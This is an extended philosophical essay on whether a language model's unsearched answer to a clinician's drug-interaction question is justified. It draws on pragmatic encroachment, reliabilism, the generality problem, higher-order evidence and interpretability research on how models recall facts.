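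A poor check can be useless when the stakes are high. A quick search might never raise a false alarm but miss half of all dangerous drug pairs. If it finds nothing wrong, the probability that the drugs are safe rises from 0.97 to about 0.985. A clinician worried about bleeding needs 0.99, so she should not prescribe them, whatever the search finds, and the search is worth nothing to her. It would have to catch just over two-thirds of dangerous pairs to change her decision. The same search is worth 0.06 to a clinician worried about a rash.

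Purists can accept all these figures. They disagree with defenders of encroachment about whether the clinician can be justified in believing that the drugs are safe while she rightly refuses to prescribe them. Brian Weatherson argues that she can't know that they are safe, because we can ignore what we know to be false when we make decisions. If she knew, she could ignore the possibility of a bleed, and prescribing would obviously be better. In his example, you hear your partner's voice in the next room, so you know that your partner is at home. Someone then offers you a bet that gives you a sweet if you are right and a thousand years of torture if you are wrong. If you still knew, you could ignore the torture and take the bet. Since you clearly shouldn't, Weatherson concludes that the offer has destroyed your knowledge.

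A purist will say that knowing something never entitles you to ignore a small chance of disaster, and that you should give that chance its proper probability, as the calculation does. This seems right to me as a rule for choosing. But the calculation uses only probabilities, not what the clinician believes, so purists still have to explain what plain beliefs are for.

The threshold for acting can't also be the threshold for belief. As L approaches zero, so does L / (G + L), so it can be sensible to act on a 10% chance when a mistake would do no harm, but nobody is justified in believing something that is 90% likely to be false. Schmidt makes the related objection that anyone who thinks stakes raise a threshold for belief would first have to say how much evidence a belief needs when nothing is at stake. She prefers to say that high stakes weaken the reasons that evidence provides, much as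 your reason to help a man in trouble is weaker if the trouble is his own fault. Mark Schroeder treats the harm an error would do as a reason to suspend judgement. On either view, the clinician who is risking a bleed should suspend judgement about the drugs until she has checked.

Georgi Gardiner's version of encroachment applies most directly to answers given without a search. She holds that to know something you must rule out the relevant ways it could be false, and that higher stakes make more remote possibilities relevant. A clinician might be able to disregard the possibility that a regulator issued a warning last month if the patient risks only a rash. If the risk is a bleed, somebody has to rule that possibility out, which a model can't do without searching.

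Practical factors other than stakes may also matter. According to Gao, some philosophers think that time pressure lowers the standard for belief, and that it can be reasonable to wait when evidence is easy to get or will arrive soon. If a friend is going to confirm later today whether her party is on, you might as well keep an open mind until then. The clinician has only a few minutes, which is a reason to settle the question, but a lookup would take seconds, so there is also a reason to do one first.

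### Nagel's alternative

Jennifer Nagel accepts that we are slower to credit people with knowledge when a lot depends on it, but denies that the standard for knowledge changes. In *Knowledge ascriptions and the psychological consequences of changing stakes* (2008), she retells the bank story with two neighbours who remember the same Saturday visit. Lo can go to the bank at any time next week, while Hi will lose his home if he doesn't get there before Monday. She thinks we expect the two to form their beliefs differently, and that this explains our reluctance to say Hi knows.

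She draws on experiments in which psychologists raised the stakes, for example by paying people for accuracy or telling them they would have to justify their choices to others. People in these conditions generally look for more information before deciding and process it more thoroughly. One survey found that making people accountable reduced sixteen biases, including oversensitivity to the order of information, but made five others worse. In one study, people estimating a student's grades were influenced by how many houseplants the student owned, and more so when the stakes were high. That effect vanished when experimenters told participants that some of the information might be irrelevant.

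Trying harder doesn't always make people more accurate. People who first considered whether Mount Everest is more or less than 2,000 feet tall gave a median estimate of 8,000 feet, while those who started from 45,000 feet gave a median of 42,550. When the experimenter supplies the starting number, paying people to be accurate doesn't reduce its influence on their estimates. Nagel concludes that higher stakes reliably increase effort but not accuracy, though more effort usually brings greater accuracy outside the laboratory.

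High stakes also delay belief. Psychologists call the desire for a settled answer the "need for closure", and Nagel compares it to a thermostat that sets the point at which we stop weighing evidence and form a belief. High stakes normally lower the need for closure, whereas time pressure and background noise raise it. So we expect Hi to still be wondering about the bank when Lo has made up her mind. If he has no settled belief, he doesn't know, and even the strictest purist can agree with that.

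A defender of encroachment can stipulate that Hi is just as confident as Lo. Nagel replies that we must then explain why Hi, who could lose his home, settles the question as readily as someone with nothing to lose. The natural explanation is that he is rushed or distracted, and both make people less accurate. His belief looks worse than Lo's because he seems to have formed it less reliably.

Nagel developed this view in *Epistemic Anxiety and Adaptive Invariantism* (2010). On this view, we expect people to balance the time and effort of collecting more evidence against the value of greater accuracy, as the clinician does when she considers ringing the pharmacist. Nagel calls the felt need for more evidence and more careful thought "epistemic anxiety", and suggests that we don't credit people with knowledge while that need is unresolved. Mikkel Gerken has also used psychology to defend a fixed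 standard, and *Knowledge Judgements and Cognitive Psychology* describes the standard he and Nagel defend as moderate.

DeRose's office case is a problem for this account. As Kim notes, Nagel can explain why Louise, with the police in front of her, denies that she herself knows. But Louise also denies that Lena knows, and Lena isn't talking to the police, so we have no reason to expect extra effort from her. Not every confident person with high stakes seems hasty, either. Suppose that Hi has spent an hour thinking carefully about the bank's hours, has no way to find out more, and ends up as confident as Lo. A defender of encroachment will say that Hi still doesn't know, because he shouldn't risk his home. Nagel could answer that a careful thinker in Hi's position would be less confident, or accept that Hi knows and is foolish to drive past the bank.

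Chandra Sripada and Stanley object that Nagel may be committed to a kind of encroachment herself. If high stakes require people to gather evidence more thoroughly, then practical factors determine which ways of gathering evidence are rational. A purist who thinks the duty to gather evidence is practical can accept this without abandoning purism.

On Nagel's account, a pharmacist's instant, confident answer about a patient's safety would worry us because we would take it as a sign of haste. Speed is a less useful sign of haste in a model, which would answer a pub quiz question just as quickly. Skipping the search matters only if it makes the answer less accurate. Because the standard of justification stays the same when the stakes rise, an answer given without a search is as well justified in the clinic as in the pub.

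### Epistemic anxiety

Nagel says little about what epistemic anxiety is. Vazard, in *Epistemic Anxiety, Adaptive Cognition, and Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, argues that it is an emotion. Someone who feels it senses that a belief is poorly supported and that this could do harm, and the unease drives them to look for more evidence. Since nobody can investigate everything, this quick signal helps people direct their effort where it matters.

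Vazard suggests that the signal misfires in obsessive-compulsive disorder. People with the disorder can be unable to stop checking the stove despite ample evidence that it is off, because a harmless question feels dangerous to them. Several studies found that they gather more evidence and take longer to decide than comparison groups. In a memoir of living with the disorder, Jeff Bell recalls that when he was a child, a boy called his name from a passing car. Two days later he was still lying awake, replaying the scene to work out who it was.

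Epistemic anxiety might instead be a response to the risk of believing something false, whether or not the mistake would cause practical harm. A person who suspects that a table only looks red because of trick lighting will check the lamp before deciding, even if nobody cares about the colour. Practical worry also doesn't always lead to inquiry. A farmer who fears a drought may store water, which protects her crops but doesn't improve her beliefs about the weather. These examples suggest that Vazard ties epistemic anxiety too closely to practical interests, but they are compatible with her view that high stakes often trigger it.

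An AI system without emotions would need some other signal to make it work harder on important questions. Bell's experience suggests that such a signal can be set too high, since a system that treated every question as dangerous would waste effort on trivial ones.

### Do ordinary people's judgements follow the stakes?

Both encroachment and Nagel's account start from the idea that people withhold the word "know" when the stakes are high. Rose, Machery and colleagues (2019), in *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, tested this with 4,504 people at 19 sites in 15 countries. Each participant read one of two stories about Bob, who wants to put off a bank deposit until Saturday. His wife warns him that many banks close on Saturdays. He replies that he knows the bank will be open, because he was there two weeks ago on a Saturday. In the low-stakes story the deposit isn't urgent, while in the high-stakes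 story the bank will reject a very important cheque if the money doesn't arrive before Monday.

To check that participants had noticed the stakes, the researchers asked how important the deposit was. The analysis included only the 78% who answered correctly. Of these, 85% said Bob's claim to know was true when the stakes were low, and 82% said so when they were high. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, with an effect size of 0.051 on a scale where 0.1 counts as small. Among individual countries, the effect was significant only in Spain, the UK and Japan, and it was small there too.

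Some participants might have been describing the situation as Bob saw it, so the researchers also asked whether he knew or only thought he knew. The figures fell to 63% for low stakes and 58% for high stakes. Changing the question shifted the results by more than 20 percentage points, compared with five for changing what Bob stood to lose. The sample was large enough to reveal a substantial effect of stakes, but this was only one story, and Bob was right in both versions.

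Other experiments do find that stakes matter. *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions*, by Kanovsky, Kim and colleagues, reports that the results depend on the method. Researchers rarely find an effect when they fix the character's evidence and ask participants whether he knows, as in the study of Bob. They consistently find one when they ask how much evidence he would need in order to know, typically with a question such as how many times a student must proofread an essay before he knows that it has no typos. *The stakes effect* (2025) cites work by Ángel Pinillos in which people required more evidence when the stakes were high, but calls the experimental record as a whole inconclusive.

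The trouble with asking how often the student must proofread is that people may answer by thinking about what he ought to do, and everyone agrees that he ought to be more careful when more depends on the essay. Wesley Buckwalter and Jonathan Schaffer concluded in *Knowledge, Stakes, and Mistakes* that the evidence up to then best supported the view that stakes don't affect ordinary judgements of knowledge.

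Studies that fix the evidence have a weakness too. Jackson, in *Are Knowledge Ascriptions Sensitive to Social Context?*, proposes that people's judgements depend on their psychological distance from a situation, which would explain why a fictional character's troubles barely affect those judgements. If so, a clinician with a real patient might judge more strictly than someone reading about the case. Francis, Beaman and Hansen (2019), in *Stakes, Scales, and Skepticism*, note that earlier studies had compared only low stakes with high ones, which can't show whether judgements change gradually as the stakes rise.

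If ordinary people hardly respond to the stakes, Nagel's psychological account also has little to explain, though this wouldn't refute her claim that the standard is fixed. The results do less to weaken the argument from action. As Kim observes, that argument depends on whether Matt may board the train without checking, and most people could be wrong about whether he knows.

### Whose stakes count?

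The model won't lose a home or a patient if it is wrong. If only a believer's own interests could raise the standard of evidence, the model would never need more evidence under pragmatic encroachment, however dangerous a wrong answer would be.

Biebel (2023), in *Pragmatic encroachment and justified group belief*, avoids this result by counting foreseeable harm to other people among the stakes. Someone who only glances at playground equipment may not be justified in believing that it is safe, because a child could get hurt. The clinician's case requires some such principle, since her patient would be the one to bleed. On this view, the danger to the patient can also raise the standard for the model, if the model can have beliefs at all.

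The model may not be able to tell that anyone is in danger. Suppose the clinician and a student send it the same question about the two drugs, without saying why, and receive the same reply. Stanley holds that high stakes can destroy knowledge even when the believer is unaware of them, so he could say that the model knows the answer in the student's conversation but not in the clinician's. Fantl and McGrath disagree, because they think that stakes affect knowledge only by affecting justification, and that facts a believer has no access to can't affect justification. They could fault the model only if the question gave some sign of the danger, such as a mention of the patient. Contextualists think the truth of "the model knows" depends on who says it, so the student can truly say that the model knows while the clinician truly says that it doesn't.

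The developer's own stakes are a poor guide to what the patient needs. If a developer earned 0.01 from each correct answer and lost 4 from each error that became public, its threshold would be 4/4.01, or more than 0.99. Its model would then refuse to answer at 97% confidence, even when a wrong answer risked only a rash. A developer that lost nothing from errors would have a threshold of zero. Developers can build a balance of stakes into a model by penalising wrong answers during training, but they have to choose the penalty before they know who will ask.

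A hospital's stakes can differ from those of the people who work there. Biebel argues that a group can therefore be justified in a belief when none of its members is, and that the members can be justified when the group is not. A hospital might lose its licence over a run of bad prescriptions, for example, while each clinician risked little for her own part.

Size alone doesn't raise the hospital's threshold. If its clinicians ask 50,000 questions a year, both G and L are 50,000 times as large, and L / (G + L) stays the same. But checking becomes more worthwhile if its burden can be spread across many questions. When the risk is a rash, a perfect check is worth only 0.12 to a clinician, so she has no reason to make a call with a burden of 0.3. Across 50,000 such questions, perfect checks are worth 6,000, which might easily justify an interaction database that checks every answer automatically.

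Regardless of whose stakes count, the clinician usually has more information about them than the model has. A plain yes from the model reflects a threshold that she can't see and may not share. An accurate probability would let her apply her own threshold, which is 0.80 if she is risking a rash and 0.99 if she is risking a bleed.

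## Can a belief be justified if its holder cannot show where it came from?

A pharmacist may remember that two drugs are safe together long after she has forgotten the book, lecturer and trials that convinced her. Much of what people believe is like this; few of us could say where we learned that Lincoln was born in 1809. The clinician's model can't trace its answer to a source either, so a defender will naturally compare that answer with the pharmacist's belief.

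### Process reliabilism and forgotten evidence

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, observes that unjustified beliefs come from processes that often lead to error, such as wishful thinking, confused reasoning, guesswork and hasty generalisation, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to truth. He concludes that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that caused it. This view, called process reliabilism, also explains why some beliefs are better justified than others. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it from far away, because brief, distant looks lead to error more often. Goldman leaves open how reliable a process must be, but he doesn't require perfection. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, still ranks reliabilism among the leading theories of justification,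 though he grants that it has well-known problems.

Memory needs separate treatment, because it can't turn a false belief into a true one. Goldman requires only that it be conditionally reliable, meaning that it mostly yields true beliefs when it starts from true ones. On this view, a remembered belief is justified if the original belief was. The pharmacist had good grounds when she learned the interaction table, and her memory has kept the belief intact, so she is still justified even if she can't defend it.

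Evidentialists have more trouble with a believer who has forgotten her source, since they consider only the evidence she has now. They usually answer that her clear recollection and her knowledge that her memory is generally good still count as evidence. Goldman replied in 1999 with the case of Sally, who read about the health benefits of broccoli in the science pages of the *New York Times* and has forgotten where she read it. Suppose she had read it in a disreputable tabloid instead. Her recollection would feel just as clear today, and she would trust her memory just as much. But if her belief was unjustified when she read the tabloid, forgetting the source shouldn't have made it justified. An evidentialist can accept this odd result and say that Sally's belief was unjustified then but is justified now.

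### Is parametric knowledge like memory?

The pharmacist's belief started from good evidence, and she acquired it through a process that tends to separate true claims from false ones. She trusted an edited reference and would have been wary of an advertisement.

The model's answer about a well-studied pair of drugs also had good evidence behind it, but other people had that evidence, and the model was trained on what they wrote. This is closer to testimony than to memory, since the model didn't form a justified belief from the trials and later forget its grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes Sanford Goldberg's account of testimony, in which a hearer's justification depends partly on how reliably the speaker formed the belief. If the speaker's belief falls just short of being justified, so does the hearer's, however carefully she listened.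 Whether a model's answer is justified would likewise depend partly on how careful people were when they wrote its training text.

It is less clear that training sorts true from false. Training rewards a model for correctly predicting the next token, even when the text repeats a common falsehood. But accurate statements about a drug tend to agree with one another and with much else in the text, while mistakes often differ from one another, so a model that predicts well will pick up many facts. Developers also filter the text and train further on answers that people or programs have checked. All this probably works better for drugs that thousands of people have written about than for a pair of drugs that appears in three case reports.

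Goldman's allowance for memory also doesn't apply to the model. A person's memory works on beliefs she already held, so we can blame an error on the earlier belief. The training text was never a belief of the model's, so its answer has no earlier justification to inherit. The whole process from text to answer therefore has to be reliable. Goldman concedes in a note that several fairly reliable steps can form an unreliable process. If 95% of the relevant text is true, training preserves 95% of that correctly, and recall gets 95% of what was preserved right, about 86% of the answers will be true, assuming errors never cancel out.

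A model's answers should be judged by how often they are right, even though the model generates them afresh instead of retrieving a stored record. Human memory also reconstructs past events, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory*, this doesn't generally make the memories false.

A model that writes out its reasoning before answering may combine claims from its weights soundly even if some of those claims are false. Its answer would then be justified under what Goldman calls "terminal-phase" reliabilism. Someone who reasons soundly from a mixture of good and bad beliefs has done as well as we could expect from where they started, but Goldman thinks that knowledge requires a belief's whole history to be sound.

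The comparison with memory therefore works best for facts that many careful people have recorded. For other claims, the model may be like Sally when her belief came from a tabloid, and its answer would look the same in both cases. Reliabilists can accept this, since they never required believers to know that their beliefs were justified. It is a bigger problem for the clinician, who has to decide what to do with the answer without knowing which case applies.

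### Norman and Truetemp

BonJour's example of Norman, a clairvoyant, is a direct challenge to reliabilism. Norman's power is perfectly reliable, so reliabilism implies that his belief about the President is justified, yet from his own point of view the belief is no better than a hunch.

In a 1990 thought experiment by Keith Lehrer, a surgeon implants a device in Mr Truetemp's head without telling him. The device measures the temperature and causes him to have accurate thoughts about it. He thinks, correctly, that it is 104 degrees. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he accepts these thoughts without reflection and has never checked them against a thermometer. Lehrer concludes that Truetemp doesn't know that it is 104 degrees, because he has no idea that his information is trustworthy. BonJour's case concerns justification rather than knowledge, but both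 cases are meant to show that a reliable source isn't enough.

Some reliabilists reply that Norman has a defeater. Goldman had already seen that reliabilism must account for defeaters. In his example, Jones has accurate memories of being seven, but his parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, falsely tell him that he had amnesia at that age and that the memories are not genuine. If Jones ignores his parents, his memories are still reliable, but he is no longer justified in believing them. Goldman therefore adds that a reliably formed belief is justified only if the believer had no other reliable process available that would have made him give it up. By such processes he means thinking through evidence one already has, and he explicitly doesn't require people to collect more. A model that skipped an easy lookup would therefore not fail his condition for that reason alone.

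Norman does not obviously fail it either, since BonJour stipulates that he has no evidence about clairvoyance. But he presumably has some about hunches, and on reflection he might realise that convictions about distant people that come from nowhere are usually wrong. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) finds several existing replies unsuccessful and develops one based on defeat, in which the mechanisms people use to monitor their own thinking, when working properly, cast doubt on such beliefs. A model is worse placed than Norman, because it has probably learned from thousands of accounts of chatbots being confidently wrong. Whether it has anything like a working monitor is an empirical question.

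Other reliabilists add a requirement about where the ability came from. Jack Lyons holds that a belief not inferred from others must come from a "primal system" to be justified. Such a system develops through learning and innate constraints, and the believer can't observe its workings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Norman fails this test if we picture his power as coming from a recent encounter with radioactive waste. Truetemp fails it because a surgeon gave him the ability ready-made. The model's ability came from learning, and perhaps its architecture can stand in for innate constraints, so it comes closer to passing than either man.

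Peter Graham's version appeals to proper function, which he explains by an ability's history. Perception has the function of producing true beliefs because producing them made it useful in the past. Truetemp's device has no such history in him. A model has a history of selection, but much of that selection was for predicting text or pleasing the people who rated its answers. On Graham's approach, the case for the model would be clearer if developers had rewarded it mainly for being right.

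John Greco requires that an ability be integrated with the rest of the believer's thinking. Truetemp's thoughts about the temperature come to him fully formed, and his other beliefs don't affect them. We could test the clinician's model for integration by adding to the prompt that one of her drugs blocks the enzyme that clears the other, or by naming the two drugs in reverse order. If its answer stayed yes after the first change, or switched to no after the second, that answer would be as isolated as Truetemp's thoughts.

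A different reply tries to explain our reaction to Norman. People keep mental lists of good and bad ways of forming beliefs, and clairvoyance resembles methods on the bad list, such as telepathy, even when the story stipulates that it works. This may explain our reaction, but it doesn't settle whether Norman is justified. It would also explain why people disagree so much about language models, which some see as a kind of encyclopedia and others as a kind of guessing.

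A neighbour who has checked Truetemp's remarks against a thermometer every day for a year and found them accurate has excellent reason to believe him, whether or not Truetemp's own belief is justified. We can therefore defend someone who relies on Truetemp without using any of these replies.

### The generality problem

Suppose the clinician's two drugs are rarely prescribed together. The hospital has checked 100,000 of the model's answers to all kinds of questions and found that 95% were right, including 90% of the 10,000 about pharmacology and 60% of the 500 about rare drug pairs. The model's "yes" belongs to all three groups, so its reliability could be put at 95%, 90% or 60%, depending on which group is used.

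All three figures are correct. A single answer is either right or wrong, and only a type of process can be right a certain percentage of the time. But the process behind any answer belongs to many types. Conee and Feldman's example is Smith, who looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and believes there is a maple tree near his house. His belief came from perception, from vision, and from seeing a maple on a sunny afternoon, and these may not be equally reliable. If we describe the process so narrowly that only one belief falls under it, its reliability is either 100% or zero, so every true belief would be justified and every false one unjustified.

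Goldman noticed the problem in 1979 and tentatively suggested that the relevant processes must apply to any subject matter. He wanted to exclude rules such as believing whatever the Pope asserts, which would be perfectly reliable if the Pope were infallible. But if we can't assess drug questions separately, we have only the 95% figure, and we would have to call an answer about a drug reliable even though four in ten such answers are wrong.

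James Beebe's solution starts with a broad type and keeps dividing it as long as a division changes the accuracy. The divisions take the accuracy from 95% to 90% to 60%, but they may not stop there. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson object that the method either leaves several candidate types or counts a belief as reliably formed exactly when it is true. For example, if the model says yes to every rare pair, we can divide the pairs into safe ones, where it is always right, and dangerous ones, where it is always wrong.

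Lyons would identify the procedure that produced the belief and any conditions that affect how well it works, such as the lighting when someone looks at a tree. For a model, one such condition might be how often a drug pair appears in the training text. If so, the relevant figure is 60%. We would have to know how the model recalls facts to be sure.

Olsson thinks we should follow ordinary usage, since people tend to settle on a moderately detailed description, such as "vision". Martin Jönsson showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions and found that they mostly agreed about how the characters had reached them. They would probably not agree about a language model. Common descriptions such as "it knew" and "it made that up" already include a judgment of the answer.

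Juan Comesaña replies that reliabilism's rivals have the same problem. Evidentialists need to explain what it is for a belief to be based on evidence, and he thinks they will have to choose between broader and narrower descriptions to do so. That may be a fair defense of reliabilism, but it doesn't help us choose between 60% and 95%.

The clinician can choose a group without a theory of justification. She wants to know how likely this yes is to be right, so she should use the narrowest group that she knows the question belongs to, provided the hospital has checked enough answers in it. With 500 answers, the 60% figure is accurate to within about four percentage points. If the hospital had checked only five and found three right, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 23% to 88%, and she would have to give more weight to the broader groups.

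She should also check when the hospital did its audit. Matthew Frise's "temporality problem" is that a process can be more reliable at one time than at another. Weather forecasting, for example, has become more reliable over the past few decades. A model can become less accurate over time, because regulators revise their guidance while its weights stay the same.

### Computational reliabilism

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) adapts reliabilism to the algorithms that scientists use, including machine learning. Durán calls his view computational reliabilism. It holds that a researcher is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it tends to give true outputs most of the time. Researchers need signs that the algorithm is reliable, but they don't have to trace how it reached a particular output.

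Durán sorts these "reliability indicators" into three types. The first concerns technical performance, such as low error rates, careful handling of data and validation against clinical records. The second concerns the science behind the algorithm, including its builders' expertise and the theories and concepts they used. The third is social and covers how other people test the algorithm, try to replicate its results and argue about whether to accept them. For the clinician's model, the hospital's audit would belong to the first type, pharmacologists' involvement in its development to the second, and a published clinical trial to the third.

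Durán uses a notorious face classifier to argue that good performance isn't enough to justify believing a system's output. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals. It scored 0.954 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a classifier tells two groups apart. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests it had found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán still thinks the network's classifications don't justify believing that someone is a criminal, since it was designed without any account of what criminality is or what causes it.

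A strict reliabilist might ask why that matters if the classifications are usually right. Durán could answer that a pattern in one set of photographs may not hold for other people, and that knowledge of the subject helps us judge whether it will. On this reading, the indicators are evidence of reliability. But his definition also requires developers to have used them in building the algorithm, so a system that was almost always right could fail to count as reliable because of how developers built it. Treating the indicators only as evidence seems better, and closer to Goldman's view.

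Durán acknowledges that an algorithm may be reliable in one place and not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States, but only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it.

### Rare but serious errors

In a 2020 talk, the philosopher Paul Humphreys objected that counting correct outputs leaves out how bad the incorrect ones are. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) illustrates the objection with a program that identifies suspects from their faces. If the program almost always finds the right person, one mistake will hardly change its success rate. But Humphreys thinks we should stop calling it reliable if that mistake puts an innocent person at the scene of a crime.

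In one real example, the Ariane 5 rocket reused software that had always worked on Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after launch in 1996, the value for the rocket's horizontal velocity became too large for the space the software had for it, and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself. One failure among many successes barely lowers the frequency of correct outputs, but nobody would have trusted that software to fly another Ariane 5.

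Durán offers four conditions under which we can keep our confidence in an algorithm after such an error. If the error was random, we can attribute it to bad luck. We can check this by running the algorithm again in similar circumstances; if the same error recurs, it is almost certainly systematic. If circumstances have changed, as when people began wearing masks in front of face-recognition cameras, we should suspend our judgement that the algorithm is reliable until the old circumstances return or someone adapts the algorithm. If we were using a poor indicator, we should replace it when a better one becomes available.

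The fourth condition covers indicators that nobody thought of. A program called NarxCare flagged a patient named Kathryn as a likely drug abuser because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Durán wants the people affected by an algorithm and experts in the field to scrutinise critical outputs like this one, and to be able to overrule the other indicators.

Durán's test for bad luck is a poor fit for language models because they usually generate text partly at random. Suppose one in ten of a model's answers about a dangerous pair is a wrong yes. A clinician who got that answer and asked again would probably get a no, so under the test she might attribute the first answer to bad luck. But the 10% error rate is a fact about the model's reliability, and she would have to ask many times to discover it. Durán's other conditions suit the clinician's case better. For example, a warning issued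 after training ended is a change in conditions, and a pharmacist's check on every yes is the sort of scrutiny he recommends.

Part of Humphreys's objection is the generality problem. The model that approved all 40 dangerous pairs in the hospital's earlier audit was still right 98% of the time overall. A reliabilist can fault it for its record on dangerous pairs without mentioning harm. When a serious error is isolated, its seriousness seems to affect whether we should use the system, not how reliable it is. Humphreys would disagree, but he then needs something like pragmatic encroachment, the view that the harm an error would do can affect whether a belief is justified.

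Durán admits that his conditions probably don't cover every case. He also thinks that if a single serious error were enough to make an algorithm unreliable, we would be asking for more than any theory of justification can provide.

### Do known error rates defeat a confident answer?

A known error rate may give someone reason to doubt a conclusion even when the evidence strongly supports it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2022), Aisha is flying an unpressurised plane and works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, which her evidence supports to a degree of 0.99. Then she notices her altitude and realises she is at risk of hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning but leaves people feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do such calculations at this height get them right only half the time.

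The altitude is higher-order evidence, which concerns how well someone is reasoning or what their other evidence supports. It has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank. Some philosophers think that Aisha should stay confident and dismiss the worry, since her evidence supports her conclusion. This seems dogmatic, and flying on with passengers would be reckless. Others think she can rationally stay confident about the fuel while believing that her confidence is probably unwarranted. Sophie Horowitz objects that if this were rational, Aisha could do the same with many calculations, count each conclusion as correct, and infer from her excellent record that she had never been impaired.

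The remaining view is that Aisha should lower her confidence to match how reliable she can expect to be, here about 50%. This requires her to set her calculation aside while judging whether to trust it. Otherwise she could argue that she must be immune to hypoxia because she got the right answer. Critics find it strange that rationality could require someone to ignore good evidence, and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio doubts that any coherent set of rules could tell us when to ignore it. Still, it is hard to believe that Aisha should fly on.

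Suppose the hospital includes its audit in the text the model receives with each question. The model is then in much the same position as Aisha. It may have learned pharmacology that supports a yes at 97%, but it also has the information that its answers about rare pairs are right only 60% of the time. If Aisha should lower her confidence, the model should lower its own to about 60%. It can't dismiss the audit on the grounds that this pair is obviously safe, because the audit casts doubt on its ability to judge rare pairs. It could reasonably stay more confident if it had independent grounds, such as a finding that all its errors involved drugs that the kidneys clear, since neither drug in this pair is one.

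An error rate doesn't defeat an answer whose stated confidence already allows for it. If the model were right about 97% of rare pairs, the audit would support its confidence. A general notice that AI can make mistakes is also too vague to defeat much, because unlike the 60% figure, it gives no reason to think this answer is less reliable than the model claims. David Christensen and Katia Vavova distinguish having good independent reason to think you are mistaken from merely lacking independent reason to trust yourself. If lacking such a reason were enough to require doubt, we would have to doubt nearly everything.

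The dispute about Aisha matters less for the clinician. Christensen points out that someone on the ground with the same charts and readings would have no reason to doubt the conclusion, because hypoxia threatens only the pilot's reasoning. A pharmacist who can work through the interaction herself is in this position. The clinician is more like a passenger who can't see the gauges but hears Aisha announce that there is plenty of fuel. She has no pharmacological evidence of her own, so for her the error rate is ordinary evidence about how far to trust a source. If the model's "yes" answers about rare pairs are no more accurate than its "no" answers, she should be about 60% confident that the drugs are safe together, below the 80% she would need even if the worst risk were a rash.

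## What is a model doing when it answers without searching?

Reliabilists judge an answer by the process that produced it, so their verdict on the yes the clinician received depends on how the model arrived at it. She can't see that on her screen, but researchers have uncovered some of it by examining models' internal activity and by altering the text that models write before they answer.

### How facts get into the weights

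After each prediction in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. If "warfarin" and "aspirin" appear together in thousands of passages, followed by "bleeding", the adjustments add up until the two names alone make "bleeding" a likely continuation. Every passage adjusts the same weights, so the effect of one article blends with the effects of all the others, and no list of sources remains. Models acquire procedures in the same way. No model could memorise every possible sum, so a model that must predict the results of many sums does better if it learns a way to add.

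A model's recall of facts about particular people, places and drugs depends heavily on how often the relevant names appear together in its training data. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found this and reports an example of its own. In one of its training corpora, only 601 of 7,731 test facts had their two names together more than ten times. The model trained on that corpus got 3.6% of the facts right, roughly what guessing among thirty options would give. But models also recall some facts whose names never appeared together. Earlier researchers attributed this to guessing a common kind of answer and to generalizing from related facts. A model's yes about two drugs rarely mentioned together could come from either.

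In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) tested the importance of names by training pairs of small models on the same text, with most names replaced by placeholders such as "PERSON184" for one model in each pair. The models trained on placeholders had almost no factual recall, but they did slightly better than their partners when given a passage containing the answer. On one reading test, a 1.7-billion-weight model scored 59.8% when trained on placeholders and 55.9% when trained on real names. A model can therefore be good at finding an answer in a text with almost no parametric knowledge of the subject.

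### From the question to the answer

When the clinician sends her question, software splits it into tokens and passes them through the model's layers. Some layers move information between tokens, so the computation at the end of the question can draw on both drug names. Others process the information gathered at each token. The final layer gives a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software picks one, such as "Yes", adds it to the text and runs the computation again to get the next token. The model produces "97%" the same way.

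*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) argues that language models don't reason. It describes a model as a function that takes the text so far, up to some maximum length, and returns a probability distribution over the next token. Training brings that distribution closer to the one in the training text, but nothing in training ensures that the function follows logic. If the function did follow logic, rewording a question without changing its logic would leave the probabilities unchanged, and experiments show that it often doesn't. Højer prefers to call the process inference, in the statistician's sense of generalising from a sample.

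His description is accurate, but it doesn't explain how the model gets from the question to the answer. Such a function could reproduce a memorised sentence or combine two separate facts, and only combining facts would resemble working out the clinician's answer from pharmacology.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to find out which of these happens. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024. They built a more readable approximation of it from 30 million "features", patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a concept, such as Texas. They traced which features influenced which others, then checked the results by suppressing or boosting features in the original model.

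The model correctly completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A more direct path also led from Dallas to Austin, so the model used an intermediate step and a memorised association at the same time.

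The researchers also described to the model a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and raised liver enzymes, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The question never named preeclampsia, but features for it were active inside the model. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested loss of appetite, which would fit a disorder of the bile system that it had also represented. This is good evidence that the original answer was based on a diagnosis of preeclampsia. In another case, a man had swollen ankles and was short of breath, and the model suggested asking about chest pain, but the researchers could not tell whether it had compared the possible diagnoses.

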